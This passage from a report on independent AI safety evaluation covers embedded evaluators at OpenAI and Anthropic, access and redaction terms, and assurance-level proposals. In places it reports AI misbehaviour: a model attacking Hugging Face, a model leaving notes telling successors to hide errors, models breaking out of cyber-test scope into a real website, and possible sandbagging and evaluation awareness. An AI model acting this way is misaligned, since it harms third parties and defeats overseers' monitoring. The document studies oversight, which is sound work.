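METR had already answered part of this criticism in its report. The researchers called the exercise an excellent precedent and thanked OpenAI for involving them during its own investigation and for sharing more data when they asked. METR had also argued in July that a narrow first investigation could give the public basic facts sooner than a full one, which might take months. By that standard the six days were worthwhile, because the public learned a great deal that was not in OpenAI's own report.

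In a footnote, the researchers acknowledged that METR's work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that a damaging report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They said this affected their judgement calls "while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process", but they stood by their substantive claims and conclusions.

The researchers deserve credit for the admission, but a reader can't tell which passages they would otherwise have written more bluntly. OpenAI also suggested changes to structure, emphasis and tone, and the researchers accepted some. METR refused payment but still had a conflict of interest, because it needed OpenAI's permission to do this kind of work again. OpenAI gave that permission in November, when it named METR as one of four outside groups that would assess its models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens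 AI safety agreement with four firms*.

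## Evaluators working inside OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI let METR's researchers into its offices in July only because something had already gone wrong. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company on a continuing basis. Under the arrangements that followed, Anthropic gives METR roughly the same access as an employee, apart from a list of exclusions. OpenAI gives each evaluator the access needed for a particular assessment, and makes the final decision about what is needed.

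### Two pledges and an accord

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the first pledge on September 12. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI was advancing too fast for safety work to keep up, citing the Hugging Face break-in as one of his two main reasons. He committed Anthropic to giving a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its models and training (how far the models do what their developers intend). NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* adds that the access would cover offices, systems and internal risk assessments.

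Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same kind of access that day, according to the AI newsletter thezvi.

In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, explains why evaluators need to work inside AI companies. Outsiders had usually tested the final version of a model shortly before release, but the behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier. A model can also do damage while only the developer's staff are using it. Some risks depend on how well the company monitors its models, which nobody can learn by questioning the model.

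On September 29, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the accord's four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" then assesses whether the monitoring works, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

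The National Law Review points out that the accord is not legally binding and carries no penalties. The accord also does not specify who counts as independent, how they should test, or whether anyone must publish the results. It therefore requires much less than the two pledges do. A developer could satisfy it with an evaluator who visited for a week and reported privately to the board.

When OpenAI announced its first agreements in November, it said the agreements supported its commitments under the accord. As thezvi notes, the announcement did not mention Altman's pledge.

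### Accenture, Faculty and the evaluators' letter

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for this work directly, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding.

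Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic through a joint group announced in December 2025. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes Accenture's role as promoting Anthropic's tools to other companies. A damaging report on Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict.

The European rules for platform audits exclude firms that have recently sold the platform related services. In an open letter in September, evaluators argued that those working inside AI companies should likewise have no other significant commercial business with them, Tom's Guide reports. Accenture would not meet that condition. The evaluators also asked for control over their own findings, broad access and protection from retaliation, according to Reuters. More than 200 researchers signed the letter,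 including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

Nonprofits that fund their own work can still depend on developers' goodwill, as METR admitted in its report on the Hugging Face incident. NPR reports that some of METR's staff also have close personal relationships with AI company employees. The field has only a few dozen organisations, so such ties are hard to avoid.

### Who controls the report

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But as late as October 5, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. To prevent leaks, the negotiators also discussed having company employees watch the embedded teams work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once.

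Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms while those firms learned how its models operate. OpenAI said that it was not asking to approve the full text of reports, and that its practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

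OpenAI's earlier contracts had been much stricter. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes contract excerpts that required evaluators to get written approval before publishing anything. Under those contracts, OpenAI's confidential information included the evaluator's own work with unreleased models and the terms of the contract. An evaluator who thought the access was too narrow would have needed OpenAI's permission to explain why.

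Apollo's agreement of November 2026 is better in this respect, because it lets Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. The harder problem is that the same fact can be both a trade secret and the main evidence of a risk. If a model learned to hide its mistakes because of how a developer calculated rewards in training, an outside expert would want to check that calculation, and the developer would have a plausible reason to redact it.

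### METR's access at Anthropic

On October 15 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company computers and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture.

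According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic bans the sharing of architecture details because it fears leaks, as evaluators may also work for other companies, but it generally tries to share them after internal approval when the stakes justify it. This is close to a presumptive limit, except that Anthropic itself decides when to lift it. METR also keeps the team separate, so that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's material.

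Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, with METR in the top tier. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after that review.

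SecureBio could get more access, but apparently by earning Anthropic's confidence. Under a presumptive limit, it could get more access, even on a first assignment, by showing that its question required it. Trust and need can conflict as grounds for access, since a new evaluator that finds something alarming may strongly need more access before it has had much chance to earn trust.

### OpenAI's four agreements

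On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that evaluators receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. These can include source code, training data, monitoring systems, conversations with staff, and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training.

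A year earlier, OpenAI had described something closer to a presumptive limit. By default, outsiders got models that were ready or intended for public use. They got deeper access, such as a version of the model that refuses no requests, "when the evaluations necessitate it". The new rule has no general default. OpenAI and the evaluator first agree on a question, which then determines the access.

A rule based on need can give evaluators much more access than the 2025 default without exposing secrets unrelated to the question. But someone has to know in advance what access is needed to answer the question. At the chatbot company in the earlier example, an evaluator with an employee's access might come across the engineer's memo about private clinics while reading old messages about the training data. Under the need-based rule, the evaluator would have to ask for those messages and explain why.

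Under employee-level access with exclusions, the developer, which knows what it has, must list what it wants to withhold. OpenAI's rule leaves much of the work of specifying access to the evaluator. Like OpenAI's rule, the European Commission's test for general-purpose models, access "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", depends on the question being evaluated, but the Commission decides what is appropriate.

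The four assignments are quite different.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Agreed claims, models and periods |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; the scope of another assessment, of monitoring, is not settled |
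| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, a handful of models and selected tests |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings |

Reinforcement learning is the phase of training in which a model learns from rewards for its responses. Within the chosen run, METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed. METR had said in October that evaluators of unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

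Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than an audit, as thezvi observes. The newsletter also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

None of the four assignments is to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is the first task on Amodei's list. Transluce may come closer to doing this in 2027, when it plans to study how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether to release a model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

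### Apollo's four claims

Apollo Research's agreement is the most detailed of the four. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its people will work inside OpenAI for four months to look for subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods that keep it or its successors aligned and under control.

Apollo had already argued, in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), that embedded evaluators should try to confirm or disprove specific safety claims by the developer. This makes disputes about access easier to judge, because an evaluator can explain which evidence would disprove the claim. OpenAI's announcement sets out four claims, which Apollo will assess in two stages:

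- Training did not incentivise subversion.
- Strong tests and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
- Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

Apollo will publish one report on training and another on the remaining claims, so the first stage is presumably about training. For that stage, OpenAI has promised Apollo access to selected public and unreleased models and checkpoints, relevant training data and test results, records of changes made during training, and monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged. Apollo will also get computing power and be able to talk with researchers. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* also lists relevant code, and the rewards and available written reasoning from reinforcement learning.

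OpenAI has disclosed that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes that advised its future versions to hide errors from users. If that run were in scope, Apollo could test checkpoints from before and after the notes appeared, then check whether attempts containing such notes had earned higher rewards. Clearly higher rewards would be strong evidence that training had encouraged the behaviour. An evaluator with access only to the finished model could not have found that evidence.

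The claim about internal use is much harder to confirm. If OpenAI's staff used a model in 10 million sessions and Apollo found no subversion in a random 10,000 of them, Apollo could be 95% confident that subversion occurred in fewer than about 3 sessions in 10,000. That would still allow for up to about 3,000 cases. Apollo also can't use its sample to draw conclusions about sessions excluded by the limits on models and periods.

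The claims have also changed slightly since Apollo first proposed them in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026). Apollo's version was that subversive reasoning "would be detected", whereas OpenAI's is that it "would be detectable", which could be true even if nobody was reading the model's reasoning. The difference may only be in the wording, because OpenAI also says Apollo will assess whether its safeguards would detect covert behaviour.

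The stages divide the work by subject. The published terms don't make access in the later stage depend on what Apollo finds in the earlier one, so this is not quite staged access.

OpenAI can withhold information because sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It can also ask Apollo to redact confidential information from its reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, though Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information or request redactions just because the information is unfavourable. That promise is hard to enforce because a company that wanted to hide an embarrassing record could often point to a trade secret in it.

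### What staff can tell an evaluator

Apollo can discuss confidential matters only with authorised employees whom OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest names. Its evaluators must send any follow-up on confidential information through OpenAI and keep a record of formal conversations. According to thezvi, they also have no access to Slack, where staff discuss their work.

Apollo can't publish something an employee told it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an OpenAI researcher mentions that a monitor was switched off for two weeks in August. If the monitoring records cover August, Apollo can check them and publish what it finds, subject to redaction. Otherwise it must ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it can't repeat what the researcher said.

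This rule makes some sense, because employees can be wrong and publishing a mistake would be unfair to the company. But such conversations are often valuable mainly because the evaluator learns where to look. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that staff "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and that the industry has no established standards for embedded evaluation. Both comments come from an NPR report summarised in Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*.

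Employees must also be willing to talk. On October 9 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

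The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. They had worked closely with the outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak had been the investigators' technical contact at OpenAI. He said OpenAI told him the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and he answered that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

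It is unclear from the public evidence which account is right. OpenAI may have had good reason to discipline people who mishandled secrets, and an evaluator's presence does not entitle employees to disclose whatever they like. But either way, an employee who knows about an awkward record that no evaluator has requested could now have a reason to keep quiet. Clear rules on what staff may volunteer would help. An approved list partly provides them, but it also lets the company know which employees are talking to the evaluators.

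In a post quoted by thezvi, Balesni later wrote that in his last week he had watched outside evaluators negotiate for small improvements in access. He said he had asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer.

### Asking for more

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners that financial regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that regulators choose the examiners and have legal powers, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic choose their own evaluators. OpenAI also approves the individual members of Transluce's team.

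Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". In a recent example, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test its Astra model before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and ended up with four days. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

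Legislation could change this balance. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) includes embedded evaluators among five principles for a law on the most capable models. Until such a law exists, an evaluator that wants more access has to persuade the company it is evaluating.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the clearest procedure for staged access. Transluce's staff start with a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with selected tests, many transcripts and the models' full written reasoning. They can ask for more access at any time, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent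 committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

The committee will also receive the unredacted report. It is part of the organisation under review, but it is further from the teams whose work Transluce is checking. A public list of refusals gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse requests unreasonably. It also helps readers distinguish questions Transluce never asked from those OpenAI would not let it answer.

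Transluce still can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction because these may be the company's most capable models, and the Hugging Face attack came mainly from an unreleased OpenAI model. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

In early December, OpenAI and Apollo publicly disputed the scope of Apollo's assessment. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI was treating part of the training of a single model as the entire scope. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), drawing on TechCrunch, reports that outside experts thought this would prevent Apollo from credibly judging whether OpenAI's models act as their creators intend. Nightingale predicted in a memo that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

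Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, answered that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access the company planned to give. He said evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, with transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while the two sides were still talking.

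Even access this narrow could produce an important finding. If Apollo discovered that the run had rewarded subversion, that alone would make OpenAI's first claim false. But Apollo could vouch only for the training it had seen if it found nothing, so the narrow scope does most to weaken the conclusion OpenAI presumably hopes for.

Neither side has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't tell whether Apollo had asked for more access and not received it, or objected to having to ask after being promised employee-like access. If the agreement had included a default allowance and a deadline for deciding requests, and both sides had published those terms, outsiders would at least know whether Apollo had reached a limit and how long it had waited for an answer.

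## Proposals that match access to the assurance wanted

OpenAI and Apollo disagreed in December about how much of the training Apollo had to see for its conclusions to be meaningful. Two papers from January 2026 propose settling that question before an audit starts. Both define levels and specify the access that comes with each. Brundage and colleagues base the levels on how confident an audit's readers need to be, while Charnock and colleagues base them on how risky the new model is.

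### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues call their scale AI Assurance Levels. Each level adds to the access given at the one below it.

| Level | Time | Access to models | Access to records and staff | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with the model's written reasoning and output scores, and safety filters the auditor can switch off | An overview of safeguards, an organisation chart, written statements about training, interviews with key staff | Most of what the company says |
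| 2: moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to the main systems, with all safeguards removable | Samples of logs and training data; records of computing use, decisions and incidents; interviews across departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving anyone |
| 3: high | Several years | White-box access to all models | Any system, process or decision; all relevant staff; internal messages about safety | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
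| 4: very high | Continuous | Weights, training data and deployment settings, with logs that reveal tampering | Everything, for several separately chosen teams, with short-notice inspections | Very little |

The paper gives an example of what an auditor could conclude at each level. After three weeks at the first level, an auditor might report finding no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This finding would cover only that system and the tests the auditor ran. At the second level, the auditor could say that it had repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. At the third level, the auditor could say that the company had done no secret training runs above an agreed size.

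In the earlier example of the medical chatbot, a first-level auditor would probably never learn of the engineer's memo about private clinics. At the second level, the auditor might notice the problem in a sample of the training data or hear about it in an interview. Only the third level includes continuing access to internal messages about safety, where the auditor might find the memo.

The second level depends heavily on sampling. A random check of the company's tests, like the inspection of five rooms drawn from fifteen in the chemical example, would probably reveal widespread carelessness but could easily miss one or two falsified results.

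The fourth level is meant to expose a developer determined to cheat. Auditors would check what the computing hardware had run by using records it produced, and take some of the hardware apart to look for tampering. They would offer rewards to employees who revealed undeclared computing power, and have specialists attack the verification system. Brundage and colleagues compare this level to arms treaty verification, and suggest that the United States and China might need something like it to check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI safety.

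### Why the first level now and the second soon

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for the most capable models in general, and the second as a near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art. The second group might include, for example, any company that produced a system in the past year that was less than three months behind the leading one.

The first level was already feasible, since evaluators had carried out early pilots. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other professions would not call this an audit, but think it is still much better than a company's self-assessment. The second level needed agreed methods and better protection for trade secrets, both of which they expected by mid-2026. Its main advantage is that auditors base their conclusions on evidence they gathered themselves, which matters more when a model could do more damage.

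They considered the third level very difficult at the time and the fourth infeasible, and thought neither would be ready before 2027 even with heavy investment. They warned that impossible demands encourage auditors to cut corners. Cost is another reason to start with the lower levels. They estimated, though with great uncertainty, that a first-level audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a second-level audit $1 million or more, and audits at higher levels several million dollars a year.

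The arrangements that developers made later in 2026 do not fully match any one level. METR's team at Anthropic has continuing access, as at the third level, but cannot see the model architecture, which white-box access would include. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident had less time than even the first level allows, but they saw internal records that the first level would not normally include. Reporting only a level would hide these differences, so an audit report would still need to list what the auditor saw.

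### Three levels for testing dangerous abilities

Charnock and colleagues address the narrower task of testing whether a model has dangerous abilities. Their scheme has three levels of access and covers the model, information about it, and time for testing.

At Access Level 1, evaluators query the model before its release, including a version that has not learned to refuse harmful requests. They can read the model's reasoning and turn off its safety filters. The developer explains how the filters work and lists the subjects it excluded from the training data, but offers only assertions about its own test results. Charnock and colleagues think this access may be enough for a minor update, or for a new model that poses little risk to society at large.

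At Access Level 2, evaluators can fine-tune the model on their own examples, see its output probabilities, and read a detailed description of how the developer ran its tests. This level may suit a model with significantly greater abilities than the previous model. Access Level 3 adds the activations and gradients, a breakdown of the training data, and the developer's full test reports. It may suit a model with a large jump in abilities when the decision to release it depends on the evaluation, or cases where technical protections make white-box access safe enough.

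The first two levels give evaluators at least 20 business days, the period in the EU's code of practice, and the third gives them longer. Even the lowest level would have been an improvement in 2025, when outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. Charnock and colleagues believe leading developers could already provide the second level without much security risk. When they wrote, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

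More of one kind of access can partly make up for less of another. For example, seeing a model's output probabilities can partly make up for having little time. But a backdoor remains very hard to find with queries alone, even for an auditor who has read all the training data.

Both schemes are partly circular, because the developer has to judge how risky a model is before deciding how closely outsiders may examine it, and the examination is supposed to help establish that risk. A developer whose own tests miss a new ability may classify the model as a minor update and offer Access Level 1, which would give evaluators the weakest tools for discovering the mistake. The proposal by Brundage and colleagues has the same problem, because it would set access partly by how risky people believe the company's systems are before the audit.

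### Finding cause for concern midway

If evaluators could get more access during an audit, starting with too little would do less harm. Suppose they are testing a minor update at Access Level 1. On the eighth day, they read in the model's reasoning that a high score might delay its release, and then see it answer several easy questions wrong. The model may be sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). The evaluators want to examine its activations for further signs, but that requires Access Level 3.

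In Charnock and colleagues' paper, the developer chooses these evaluators' level of access. The paper provides no rule for moving to a higher level during an evaluation and nobody to settle a dispute about the move. It leaves to future research the question of when evaluators need deeper access.

Brundage and colleagues go further and want auditors to be free to change the scope of their work as it proceeds, because important problems may appear only after it has begun. They also warn that a company can use a narrow scope to keep its promises only in form. They propose independent mediation of disputes over access, and arbitration, perhaps by a future oversight body for AI auditors, when the two sides cannot agree about findings or redactions. They do not specify what an auditor must show to get more access, how many days a mediator has to decide, or what the auditor may see in the meantime.

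They are more definite about changes to the model. An audit's conclusions would automatically stop applying after a material change, such as a new version or a different safety setting, until someone had reviewed the change. A serious incident could also prompt a new review. The evaluators who suspect sandbagging have neither a new version nor an incident to trigger a review, so they would have to rely on whatever their contract allows.

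The problem largely disappears at the third assurance level, where everything the company does is presumptively in scope and auditors may examine any area of concern. Auditors at that level don't have to justify going further, as they would under a presumptive limit. But developers are not expected to reach it soon. At the first two levels, auditors will still reach the limits of their access, and a numerical allowance with a rule for raising it would give them a basis for requesting more. Neither paper sets such an allowance, though Brundage and colleagues come closest by asking that even the most basic access have "permissive rate limits".

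### Which kinds of access are most dangerous

A developer or mediator deciding whether to widen access needs to know what could go wrong. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) try to set this out systematically in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the British defence think tank RUSI. They had support from Google and consulted 39 experts. The report's Access–Risk Matrix rates how much each kind of access would contribute to each of several dangers. "High" means an attack would be much harder without that access. The table shows part of the matrix, with a dash where the matrix gives no rating.

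| Access | Theft of the model | Learning how to build a similar one | Tampering with the model | Getting round its safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Reading the internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Changing the internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
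| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

No kind of access is free of risk, and the ability to change a model is the most dangerous. This complicates any scheme that moves from shallow access to deep. Charnock and colleagues put fine-tuning, which changes a model, at their second level and reading all its activations at the third. By the matrix's ratings, an evaluator at the second level could already have a more dangerous kind of access than the one added at the third. The risk of fine-tuning depends heavily on how the developer provides it. An evaluator who fine-tunes a separate copy on the developer's own computers can't alter the model that the public uses.

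The danger also depends on what the recipient can take away. In 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and the weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. An interface that ran the researchers' tests on Meta's own computers would have let them study the model without receiving its weights.

Hurel and colleagues describe their ratings as indicative. They rest on research, reported incidents and expert opinion, and some of the attacks are still hypothetical. The ratings do not estimate how much the access would help an auditor, which a proportionality test would also need to consider. Because they are rankings, they cannot be used in the ratio of benefit to risk that Cen and colleagues propose for courts. They are most useful for working out which safeguard a particular request needs.

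### Clean rooms and limits on time and queries

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes several such safeguards for a company's own audit department, which may include outside specialists. The same methods work for third-party auditors.

The basic principle is least privilege, which means each person sees only what their part of the audit requires. Generalists who check how the company makes decisions would read policies and governance documents on its ordinary systems. Only technical specialists would see model weights or detailed records of security incidents, and they would see them in a clean room.

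A clean room is a closed environment where people can examine secret material but cannot take it away. The specialist works on a computer that is cut off from outside networks, can reach only approved models, and has no working clipboard, external drives or screen capture. The system logs everything the specialist does. For the most sensitive items, such as the keys that encrypt the weights, the specialist would have to work in a secure room at the developer's headquarters.

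Logging can conflict with an auditor's independence, which is why the European Commission can have it switched off during an evaluation. Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers review the pattern of an evaluator's queries for signs of copying, while Brundage and colleagues want test environments that prevent the developer from observing the tests. A cap on queries avoids some of this conflict, because the developer can count queries without reading them.

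Secure hardware may eventually let auditors and developers keep their material hidden from each other. Brundage and colleagues mention a trial of such hardware by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. So far the approach has worked only on small systems that are not in commercial use.

Time limits and rate limits are simpler. The auditor gets access to something sensitive for a fixed period and can make only a limited number of queries. OpenAI used both in 2025 when Apollo Research tested the o3 and o4-mini models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals the developer did not intend. Apollo could read the models' internal reasoning, which might reveal a hidden aim that the final answers did not. The limits could make copying harder while leaving Apollo enough to study.

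This is close to the numerical part of a presumptive limit, but Gomez and colleagues give no figure for Apollo's allowance and no rule for raising it. OpenAI has since made such access more routine. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), the company provides reasoning records when evaluators need them to assess deception or sandbagging, and METR and Apollo have used them since GPT-5.

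In a later test, an auditor who saw only the model's answers would have missed a reason for caution. Apollo indicated to GPT-5.5 that high scores might block its release or cause OpenAI to remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered correctly, which suggested that it was not sandbagging. But in 52% of these samples, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test, while none of the comparison samples showed such signs.

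Too low a limit can also make a model look less capable than it is. In one of the UK institute's cybersecurity tests, raising the allowance from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. OpenAI advises evaluators to report such a score as the result for that allowance rather than as the most the model can do.

The same curve could be evidence that an auditor needs more computing. An auditor whose results were still improving when the allowance ran out would have a stronger case for more than one whose results had levelled off. This would work only for tests that improve with more computing, and would not help the evaluators who want to see activations.

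If an auditor cannot get necessary technical access even with these protections, Gomez and colleagues say it should offer only limited assurance and explain how the gaps affect its conclusions. Financial auditors do much the same. Sometimes an auditor can avoid the problem by asking a narrower question. METR reviewed how OpenAI had checked whether gpt-oss-120b, a model it was about to release, could become dangerous after hostile fine-tuning. METR judged OpenAI's method from documents alone, without testing the model itself.

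### When outside tests went wrong

In the summer of 2026, several outside tests harmed or endangered people who were not involved in them. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on August 4 that its models had exceeded the intended limits of cybersecurity tests at two outside evaluators.

The UK AI Security Institute allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, to create conditions close to those of a real attacker. The models were supposed to attack only a simulated network. The institute found 19 events in which models went outside the permitted scope. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another company's models. The institute noticed the activity three days after the test began and contained it within about an hour. It thought one cause might be that nobody had told the models how they could and could not use the internet.

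The other evaluator, the security firm Irregular, meant to keep its test offline but misconfigured it. A model broke into a real website whose address happened to match the name of a fictional target. Kovacs of SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents connected with Irregular's tests.

These cases are good evidence that outside access can cause real harm, though not the model theft or trade secret leaks that developers usually cite when they refuse it. The danger came from what the models could reach and from the missing safeguards, and OpenAI's own test had led to the attack on Hugging Face the same month. The matrix has no column for this danger because Hurel and colleagues focus on what people might do with access and largely set aside misbehaving models. A proportionality test that weighs only the risk to the developer would also miss it, because the website's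 owner was neither the developer nor the auditor.

A cap on queries would not have prevented either incident unless it had been low enough to stop the test. Isolation, close monitoring and clear instructions would have been more useful. But an isolated test shows less about what a model could do on the open internet, so evaluators will sometimes have good reason to ask for a riskier setting.

OpenAI responded by announcing a review of its terms for outside testing, covering how it agrees the scope of a test, how it assesses requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and what it expects on isolation, passwords, monitoring and the conditions for stopping. Three days later, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to give outside testers recommended security controls for higher-risk work. The incidents were probably not the only reason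 for this promise, because OpenAI had just concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber abilities in Astra, its next model.

Both announcements suggested that terms would be stricter but did not specify them. Under the process OpenAI described, evaluators would request the riskier settings and OpenAI would assess each request. This resembles a requirement to show need, but neither announcement mentioned a way to challenge a refusal.

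## Experiments on what more access adds to an audit

Anyone ruling on a request for more access needs some idea of what it would add to the audit. Simple statistics can often show in advance what extra queries would add. To find out what deeper access adds, researchers have run experiments, mostly on models in which they had planted a fault so that they could check whether an auditor found it.

### What a fixed number of queries can settle

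Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in a fraction p of conversations, and an auditor tests n conversations chosen independently and at random. Each has a 1 − p chance of going well, so the chance that all n go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that remains plausible after a clean result is the one that would produce such a result only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

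An auditor who sees no failures in 1,000 queries can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.3%, but can't rule out a lower rate. A chatbot that fails once in 1,000 conversations would pass this test more than a third of the time. If it held a million conversations a day, it would fail in about 1,000 of them. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 queries. If the auditor and the developer agree on the failure rate that matters, they can work out a sensible default cap on queries before the audit starts.

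Comparing two groups often takes more queries. If the auditor sends n queries for each group, and the chatbot makes errors at rates p₁ and p₂, the standard error of the measured gap is

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times as large. The product p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25, which it reaches when p is one half. In the worst case, then, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.5/n). For a margin of 3 percentage points, n = 0.5 × (1.96/0.03)², or about 2,130 queries per group.

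If both error rates are near 5%, about 405 queries per group are enough. Halving the margin takes four times as many queries. For the medical chatbot, 400 Spanish queries per group gave a margin of about 2 points, larger than the measured gap of 1.5 points. With 4,000 per group, the margin would be about 0.65 points.

An auditor can sometimes use fewer queries by choosing each batch based on earlier answers. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) tested this on a hate speech detector and GPT-4.1-mini, and found that it substantially reduced the number of queries needed to measure differences between groups.

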